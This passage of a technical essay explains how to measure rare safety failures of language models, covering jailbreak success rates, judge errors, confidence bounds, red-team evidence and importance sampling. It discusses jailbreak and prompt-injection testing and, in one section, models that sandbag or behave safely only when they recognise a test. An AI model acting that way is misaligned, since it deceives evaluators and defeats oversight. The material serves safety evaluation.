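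They also tested how often repeated sampling succeeds without an attack. They sent 160 unaltered prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each, with a setting that makes the output very random. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31 percent for one response per prompt and 88 percent for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, most of which stayed below 60 percent on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. A new jailbreak that gets 50 tries per prompt should still have to outperform the same number of tries with the unaltered prompt.

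More random output helps the attacker here even when the success rate for a single response does not change. In another of their experiments, that rate stayed at about 20 percent across most settings, while the rate at which at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose as the output became more random. Two extreme cases show how this is possible. If 20 prompts out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20 percent for both one response and 49. If all 100 prompts succeed 20 percent of the time, the rate for one response is also 20 percent, but with 49 responses nearly every prompt succeeds at least once. More random settings moved the model from something like the first case towards the second.

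Two success rates may not be comparable even when testers count attempts in the same way. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included harmless ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one prompt in ten would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger, and that includes their own figure of 83 percent.

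Judge errors can distort a comparison as well. If a is the true success probability, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, the expected attack success rate is

$$t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success probability, 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless responses, which gives a measured success rate of 0.46. On the second, it correctly flags 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, which gives 0.60. The second system looks clearly less safe, although the two are equally safe. A judge's error rates can differ between models in practice. Earlier researchers found that their judges often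 mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Two success rates can sometimes be compared even when the numbers of attempts differ. In another test in Anthropic's system card, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 percent of the time against GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5. Since extra attempts can only help the attacker, Opus 5 would also have had the lower rate with one attempt each. In the comparison of generation exploitation with GCG, however, the difference in attempts favoured the winning method, so it could help explain the result.

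Two attack success rates that meet both conditions are comparable, but neither is a failure probability. To estimate that probability, the tester would have to draw prompts from the deployment distribution, send them unaltered, take one response to each and use an accurate judge, and the test would then no longer be an attack. A more limited test would use only harmful requests, in the proportions in which real users send them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the assistant complies with 2 percent of those, it fails on a harmful request once in every 50,000 requests overall. This figure leaves out failures on innocent requests, which may account for most of the failures, as in region B.

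According to OpenAI, tests across the industry generally include prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial, and developers have used these tests both to find failures and to predict how often models will misbehave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that replaying earlier conversations predicted those rates better.

### What a fixed search can rank

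A defender of attack success rates can reply that developers mostly need comparisons. If the attacker, judge, prompts and budget stay the same and only the model changes, a lower rate should mean a more resistant model, even if nobody can interpret the absolute number. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, for example, an investigator model probes each Claude model in about 3,200 sessions, and a judge scores the behaviour. Anthropic says the absolute scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

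Its results for hidden malicious instructions support this argument. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in three settings, with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.93 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 |

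Opus 5 has a much lower rate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in all three settings, so that improvement probably doesn't depend on one peculiar test. The order of the three newer models is less stable. Sonnet 5 does best in coding and in the browser but worst of the three in computer use, and Mythos 5 does about as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser. The choice of scenarios can also matter a great deal. All the successful attacks on Opus 5 in computer use came from one of the 14 scenarios, so its rate would have been zero without it.

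Keeping the search fixed can also misleadingly favour newer models. In the coding test, the attacker had trained on an earlier set of models before it attacked the latest ones. In CAISI's experiment, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version did, until the red team built attacks for it. A fixed search also eventually stops being informative. Anthropic retired one benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

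Finding more failures in one version of the assistant than in another does not show which is safer in ordinary use. Suppose one version has only region A repaired and another has only region B repaired. The fixed search finds no failures in the first version and 500 in the second, so the first ranks as safer. In ordinary use, however, the first fails 10,000 times a day and the second once. The ranking is correct for an attacker who searches in the same way, but ordinary users are safer with the second version.

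Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a good reason to think that most real attackers would do worse, so a strong search can be a conservative test for them. But an attacker with a better method might do better, and the argument doesn't apply to failures that ordinary users run into by accident.

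Found failures also help developers decide what to measure. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. Running the malicious program did much more damage than sending the email and had a high success rate. Stealing large amounts of the user's data succeeded less often but was still serious enough to need attention. A developer with limited time can use such results to choose which failure rates to estimate carefully.

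How much this helps depends on how the developer defines failure. Suppose the 500 hits from region A all contain dangerous medical advice. If the developer counts dangerous medical advice in response to any request as a failure and checks a million requests drawn from real use, about ten failures should turn up, almost all of them from region B. If the developer counts only failures on inputs with strings of meaningless characters, the failure probability will be one in a billion, and the developer won't discover region B.

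## Random sampling and what a clean result shows

A tester who checks a million requests from real use and counts the failures is doing direct sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method. The tester draws cases from the deployment distribution, runs the system once on each case just as it runs in use, and estimates the failure probability as k/n, where k is the number of failures and n is the number of trials. The estimate doesn't depend on how well anyone can search for failures, and the tester only has to be able to draw cases, without knowing how probable each one is. However, rare failures seldom turn up in a random sample.

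### How many trials an estimate needs

Let p be the failure probability P(E), a single number. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the tester expects np failures, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the expected number gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

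The approximation works because 1 − p is very close to 1 when failures are rare. The precision therefore depends on the expected number of failures, regardless of how many successes accompany them. With ten expected failures, the relative error is about 32 percent, so a second test of the same size could easily find seven failures or thirteen. A relative error of 10 percent requires 100 expected failures, and halving the error takes four times as many trials.

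If the failure probability is one in a million, the tester needs 100 million trials to expect 100 failures. At ten seconds per response, one copy of an assistant would take about 32 years to run them, and a thousand copies would take about 12 days. A person judging one response per minute without a break would need 190 years.

Even a fairly large sample can leave a wide range of plausible failure rates. Angell and colleagues give the example of estimating a rate of one in 1,000 from 10,000 responses, which means ten were harmful. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018 (their footnote misprints the upper end as 0.00018), so the upper end is almost four times the lower.

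### The rule of three

A clean result gives an estimate of 0/n, which is zero for ten trials and for ten million. A tester can learn more by asking which failure probabilities would have made a clean result unlikely. The chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

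The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would find no failures, so statisticians call 3/n a 95 percent upper confidence bound. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

Suppose 10,000 requests drawn from real use produce no failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 failures a day if the assistant handles a billion requests a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 3 billion clean trials, or three days' worth of requests.

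| Failure probability | Trials for a 10 percent error | Clean trials for a 95 percent bound at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), where they applied it to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

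### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same limit with flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure probability.

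Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut: repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to repair 23 faults to meet the requirement. Waiting for the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining fault appears more rarely than the last.

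Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures should lead someone to expect next. A confidence bound can't answer this, because it is not a probability that the failure rate lies below some value. To get such a probability, one has to start with a belief about the rate and update it. If someone begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

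$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. The same formula works for requests. After 10,000 clean responses, the assistant has an even chance of answering the next 10,000 requests without a failure, but only about one chance in 100,000 of answering a billion requests in a day without one.

Someone with good reason to trust the system before testing can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an engineer wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

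A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. Further training can similarly change a language model's response to any input, so a clean result for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

Faster computers have since made far longer tests practical. Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered their basic message valid. They added that when trials are easy to run, the main doubts are about whether the test equipment and the detector can be trusted. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much a tester can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

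### Ten thousand responses to the same request

Direct sampling can also estimate the per-query probability for a single request. Angell and colleagues did this on a large scale with the 313 harmful requests and five open models described earlier. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the judge flagged at least one response as harmful.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 random responses |
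|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

A clean greedy response puts no statistical bound on the per-query probability of failure, because it isn't a random draw. For one clean random response, the exact form of the rule of three gives a bound of 95 percent, so the model could be failing on that request nearly every time. After 10,000 clean random responses, the bound is 3 in 10,000, but it holds only for that exact wording.

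The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy responses. Angell and colleagues report that with random sampling, Llama at first gives harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but this changes after 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples, the share of requests that have received at least one harmful response is about 10 percentage points higher for Llama.

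If the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless response in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear in the right-hand column even for a model that never failed. But the judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9 percent of Olmo's requests, so false alarms affected at most that share. If the judge is about equally reliable on the other models, false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge may be less reliable on those models, though, so a person would have to check a sample of the flagged responses to estimate how many are false alarms.

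Like attack success rates, these percentages do not measure how often a model fails in use. The experiment required more than three million responses per model, and Angell and colleagues later developed an estimator that needs far fewer.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

A tester often wants to know whether a model fails at an unacceptable rate or at, say, half that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a test result favours one rate over the other. This ratio is the probability of the result if the higher rate is true, divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 favours the higher rate, a ratio below 1 favours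 the lower rate, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark called AdvBench, and failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. The chance of a clean result is 0.999<sup>520</sup>, or about 59 percent, at the higher rate and 0.9995<sup>520</sup>, or about 77 percent, at the lower one. The ratio is 0.77. For exactly one failure, the ratio is

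$$\frac{0.001}{0.0005}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{519} \approx 1.54$$

If the tester initially considered both rates equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 44 percent, and a single failure raises it to about 61 percent. Both results are weak evidence, though the failure is stronger evidence than the clean result.

Kaur then argues that this order reverses when failures are more common. Above a threshold rate, about 0.13 percent for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, and Kaur's abstract describes it as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". The ratios for three pairs of rates show why that wording needs care.

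| Higher rate | Lower rate | Failures expected at the higher rate | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.04 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.2 | 0.073 | 0.146 |

In the 0.2 percent row, a clean result and a single failure shift the odds in opposite directions, and the clean result shifts them further. At 1 percent, both results favour the lower rate, because the tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate. The count favours the higher rate only if there are at least four failures in 520 prompts.

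Kaur's calculation that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure at 1 percent is arithmetically correct, but it compares only the strength of the evidence and ignores which possibility each result supports. Kaur's table also lists only the strengths, although Kaur acknowledges in the accompanying text that a single failure can support the safer possibility. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a single failure that supports the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

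None of this applies to whether the model can fail at all. A reproducible failure nearly settles that question, while a clean result barely affects it if failures are rare. Kaur treats this question separately and warns against comparing the two kinds of evidence on one scale.

The ratios are most useful for planning a test. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds between the higher and lower failure rates. Release is then justified only if the odds of the higher rate are 1 to 100 or lower. If the lower rate is half the higher one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials for a higher rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent.

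### How much a failed search counts for

The same reasoning applies to a red team that searches and finds nothing. Let q<sub>unsafe</sub> be the probability that the search would succeed against an unsafe system, and q<sub>safe</sub> the probability that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. The likelihood ratio of a failed search is

$$\frac{1-q_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-q_{\text{safe}}}$$

The rates in this table are invented. The first three pairs are Kaur's.

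| Success on an unsafe system | Success on a safe system | Ratio after a failed search | Probability of "unsafe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 45% |

A failed search is strong evidence of safety in the 0.9 and 0.1 case, because the search would probably have succeeded on an unsafe system and not on a safe one. It moves the odds as far as about 4,400 clean prompts would in Kaur's comparison of 0.001 with 0.0005. When the search succeeds equally often on both kinds of system, its failure shows nothing, however impressive its attack success rate. A weak search also shows little, because it would probably have failed in any case. (A caption in Kaur's paper puts the gap between the 0.9/0.1 and 0.9/0.85 searches at two orders of magnitude, but the paper's own figures make it a factor of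 about five per search, measured in bits.)

A search could succeed 90 percent of the time against a safe system, because "safe" here means that failures are acceptably rare in use, and a determined attacker may still find one. The search that returned the same 500 failures for two very different assistants is an example.

A red team can estimate q<sub>unsafe</sub> with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. The team runs its whole search against that model several times and counts how often it succeeds. Kaur claims that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. If ten independent searches all succeed, the 95 percent lower bound on q<sub>unsafe</sub> is still only 74 percent, because a search with that success rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. With q<sub>unsafe</sub> at that lower bound and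 q<sub>safe</sub> at 0.1, one failed search on the real target lowers the odds that it has the behaviour by a factor of about 3.5.

The success rate on safe systems, q<sub>safe</sub>, is harder to measure because the team needs a system it already knows is acceptably safe. If the team can only show that q<sub>safe</sub> is below some value, it can use that value in the formula, which treats the failed search as the weakest evidence of safety that the bound allows.

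### When the trials are not independent

An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one search, not 100 independent trials. Kaur explains that to repeat the trial, a different operator, or the same program with a new random seed, has to start over with no information from the first search. Counting every prompt as a trial would make a search that found no failures look far more convincing than it is.

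Benchmarks have a milder form of this problem, because their makers often write many prompts from a few templates. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle similar versions safely too. For groups of m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ (rho), statisticians approximate the effective number of trials by

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur cautions that putting the smaller number into the ordinary formula gives only a rough estimate, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

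Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same difficulty. Suppose a tester draws 100 requests from real use, takes 100 responses to each and finds no failure in the 10,000 responses. If the request alone determines whether the assistant fails, the tester has run only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 percent rather than 0.03 percent, which at a billion requests a day allows up to 30 million daily failures instead of 300,000.

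Kaur found a published case in which the two kinds of count are hard to separate. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that do so in five samples. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can work out the chance that a single response is harmful, which is what matters to a user.

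Engineers have also tried to avoid long tests by assuming that separate safeguards fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in 10 billion. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which programs written by different teams failed together more often than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program is more likely to fail on an input where the other fails. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a language model and its safety filter is also assuming independence, and has to test the two together to check it.

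### When the system behaves differently under test

Every bound so far assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Kaur cites research showing that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations. A model that recognised a test could likewise behave safely during it and less safely afterwards.

Suppose a model recognises a share d of the test cases and never fails on those, but behaves normally on the rest. If it is equally likely to recognise cases on which it would otherwise fail, the bound after n clean trials becomes

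$$\frac{3}{n(1-d)}$$

If the model recognises a test with probability d = 0.99, only about 100 of 10,000 clean trials provide any evidence, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use is 3 percent. More trials lower the bound as long as some go unrecognised, but the tester has to know d to calculate it. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can put a bound on how often it fails in use.

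A positive control doesn't always solve this problem. A red team may succeed nine times out of ten against its reference model because that model doesn't notice the test. If the real target does notice, the search is much less likely to succeed, and a failed search is weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

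## Estimating rare failures with weighted samples and with splitting

When failures are rare, nearly all directly sampled cases are harmless. Importance sampling draws cases from another distribution, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Multilevel splitting keeps the original distribution but copies the partial runs that come nearest to failure. Engineers and physicists used both methods long before anyone applied them to language models.

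### Weighting each sample

Let x stand for everything random in one trial, including the system's response, so that each x either fails or doesn't. Let h(x) be 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then the sum of p(x)h(x) over all x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), the probability of x under the proposal distribution, leaves the sum unchanged:

$$P(E) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

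The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from q, in which a failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the weight of the case. To estimate this average, the tester draws n cases from q, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n.

Suppose 20 percent of the cases drawn from q fail, and each failure is 200,000 times as likely under q as under p. Each failure then has a weight of 1/200,000, and the estimated failure probability is 0.2 × 1/200,000, or one in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 cases should expect 200 failures, which gives a relative error of √(0.8/200), or about 6 percent. Direct sampling would need 250 million trials to reach the same relative error.

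The estimate is this precise only because all the failures have the same weight. If one of the 200 had a weight of 0.001 instead, the estimate would double to about two in a million, and half of it would come from a single case that the next test might not include.

The proposal q must also give nonzero probability to every failure that p can produce. The tester never draws a failure that has zero probability under q, so the estimate leaves out its contribution. Harmless cases can have zero probability under q because they add nothing to the sum. Angell and colleagues more strictly require q to give nonzero probability to every response the original model can give. Nobody knows beforehand which responses are harmful, so this stricter condition is easier to guarantee.

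The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability under p. Every weight then equals P(E), so a single draw would give P(E) exactly. But calculating this proposal's probabilities requires already knowing P(E), so practical methods only approximate it.

### A less safe copy of the model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues estimate the per-query probability of a harmful response to a fixed request. They sample responses from an altered copy of the model under test (the proposal). They adjust the copy's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it writes) to make harmful responses more common, without retraining it. A judge marks the harmful responses, and each one gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

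A language model computes a probability for every token, so the weight of a response is a product of ratios, one per token. Small differences compound over a long response. If the copy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the original does, the weight is 1/1.05<sup>200</sup>, or about one in 17,000. Two similar responses can therefore have very different weights. A stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often but makes the weights more uneven.

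Two adjustments keep the copy close to the original. One averages the copy's token probabilities with the original model's, which also guarantees coverage. The other has the copy write only the opening of the response and lets the original model finish it, so every later ratio is exactly 1. Angell and colleagues tried combinations of these settings on 10 percent of the requests. They chose the combination they estimated was closest to the ideal proposal and used it for every request.

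They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five open models from their repeated-sampling experiment. For most requests, 1,000 responses from the altered copy gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Across their tests, they report that the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also say that 500 samples can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 directly sampled responses would contain no failures about 95 percent of the time.

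The method also worked for failures on harmless requests. Angell and colleagues tried it on 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two faults, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user against the facts) and hallucination (making things up). On both models they tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer fault.

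These comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates. The reference values come from 10,000 direct samples, too few to accurately estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out requests for which those samples contained no harmful response. Leaving these requests out also distorts the comparison. For example, a request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 tries. If it does, the comparison includes it with a reference value at least ten times too high.

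The estimator nevertheless gives much smaller numbers. For one question, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimates Phi-4's probability of a harmful response at five in a trillion. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same question is exactly zero, which means only that the judge flagged none of the sampled responses. For one paraphrase of the question, the same model's estimated probability is 0.14.

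### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting needs a graded score s that rises as a run gets closer to failure. The tester sets thresholds L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>K</sub>, and a run that reaches the last one has failed. Since a run must reach every lower threshold on the way, the failure probability is a product:

$$P(E) = P(s \ge L_1)\; P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \cdots P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

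In the collision avoidance example, the score rises as two aircraft come closer to violating the required separation. The tester simulates 1,000 flights, and 100 of them reach the first threshold. The tester drops the other 900 and copies the 100 to get back to 1,000. Each copy starts at the moment the original flight crossed the threshold and continues with new random disturbances. If a tenth of the flights pass the threshold at each of six stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million.

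In the ideal case, where all the runs at each level are independent, the squared relative error of one level is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six levels together contribute about 0.054, so the relative error is the square root of that, about 23 percent. The tester has used 6,000 runs, most of them only partial. Direct sampling would need 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million, runs for the same relative error.

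In practice the error is larger, because copies share a history. If all 1,000 flights at the last level descend from two of the original ones, the estimate depends heavily on those two. Repeating the whole procedure several times shows how much the result varies. If the system is deterministic, exact copies of an input all end the same way, so testers change each copy slightly at random, using a procedure that preserves the distribution of inputs above the threshold.

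Splitting also depends on how well the score predicts failure. If most near mid-air collisions came from pilots suddenly diving from a comfortable distance, the flights closest to failure at the first threshold would not be the most likely to fail, and copying them would help little.

### Copying and merging partial answers

Liu and colleagues apply weighted ensemble, a related method from molecular simulation, to language models. The model starts many responses to the same prompt, each with an equal weight. At several checkpoints, the program groups the unfinished responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in sparse bins and removes some from crowded ones, so that each occupied bin holds about the same number.

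Suppose the program follows eight partial stories, each with weight 1/8. Seven look harmless and one looks as if it might turn toxic, so they go into two bins with four places each. The harmless bin's total weight is 7/8, so its four remaining stories get 7/32 each. The other bin's total weight is 1/8, so the four copies of its story get 1/32 each. The weights still add up to one. If one of those copies ends up toxic, it adds 1/32 to the estimate. Direct sampling with eight stories could only give estimates in multiples of 1/8.

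This procedure doesn't bias the estimate. Take a bin with total weight W and n places, which the program fills by drawing responses at random in proportion to their weights. A response of weight w fills each place with probability w/W, so it gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so together the copies have an average weight of

$$\frac{nw}{W} \times \frac{W}{n} = w$$

That is the weight the response had before. The original model writes every token, so the tester doesn't need to correct for sampling from a different distribution. The estimate therefore equals the failure probability on average, however the tester chooses the bins. Poor bins only make the estimate less precise.

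A toxicity score is not very informative early in a response, when there is little text to score. Liu and colleagues therefore first group responses by the model's internal activations, which may contain early signs of what the text will become, and later switch to the toxicity score. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, they ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. By directly sampling about a million stories, they estimated the probability of a toxic one at 1.24 in 100,000.

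| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations and then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |

An efficiency of 2.2 means that direct sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples for the same precision. Liu and colleagues don't report the efficiency of importance sampling, but it can be calculated from the standard deviation with their formula. Their version of Angell and colleagues' method was less efficient than direct sampling here, whereas the method gave a 10- to 20-fold saving in the original experiments.

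Weighted ensemble gave a small but real gain in this test, with the best of several ways of choosing the bins. The standard deviation is larger than the average estimate, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories, and its relative error of about 28 percent is too large to tell which of two averages a few percent apart is more accurate.

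Liu and colleagues estimated failure probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, using 1,024 samples per run. Weighted ensemble, averaged over five runs, came closer to the reference probability than importance sampling did for requests about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods. For disinformation, the reference was 2.59 percent, and weighted ensemble gave 2.23 percent and importance sampling 1.79 percent. For harassment, the reference was 3.79 percent and the estimates were 3.19 and 2.13 percent, respectively. For illegal goods, the reference was 0.25 percent and the estimates were 0.31 and 0.57 percent.

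However, these failures are not very rare. Direct sampling with 1,024 responses would give standard deviations of about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.16 percentage points. The reported spreads for weighted ensemble are 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07. If those are standard deviations, as in the story test, the method was more precise than direct sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three.

### One predictor for finding failures and estimating risk

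A search for failures can also supply the proposal distribution for an estimate. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. One of their estimators adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreak method that looks for one string that works. Their version takes a random walk through inputs, favouring those that make the target token more likely, in a way that lets them weight each input correctly.

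Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had already used one learned predictor both to find failures and to estimate their probability. They tested two agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The tester could choose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose) but not the random events that followed.

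A typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a predictor to learn from its failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on data from earlier in the agents' training, when they fell more often. The predictor estimates f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. This assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

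To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions from their normal distribution, picks the one with the highest predicted f(x) and runs the agent from there. It repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. Using the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running the simulation.

To estimate the failure probability, the program also draws starting conditions from the normal distribution, but accepts each one with probability √f(x). A condition with f(x) = 0.25 has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, and one with f(x) = 0.0001 has a 1 percent chance. The program runs the agent only from accepted conditions and weights each failure by the overall acceptance rate divided by √f(x).

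Accepting conditions in proportion to the square root of f(x) gives the most precise estimate when the outcome is still random after the tester has chosen x. If every condition has some chance of failure, accepting them in proportion to f(x) would be no more precise than direct sampling, because the few failures from low-risk conditions would have very large weights.

| Task | Method | Driving: episodes | Humanoid: episodes |
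|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure | With the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the probability | Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the probability | With the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the numbers of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95 percent of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the search effort about 3,100-fold but the estimation effort only 34-fold. For driving, the reductions were 198-fold and 14-fold. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas estimating the probability requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes much to it.

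The estimates also helped the tester choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. With the predictor, the tester could select an agent more than three times as reliable.

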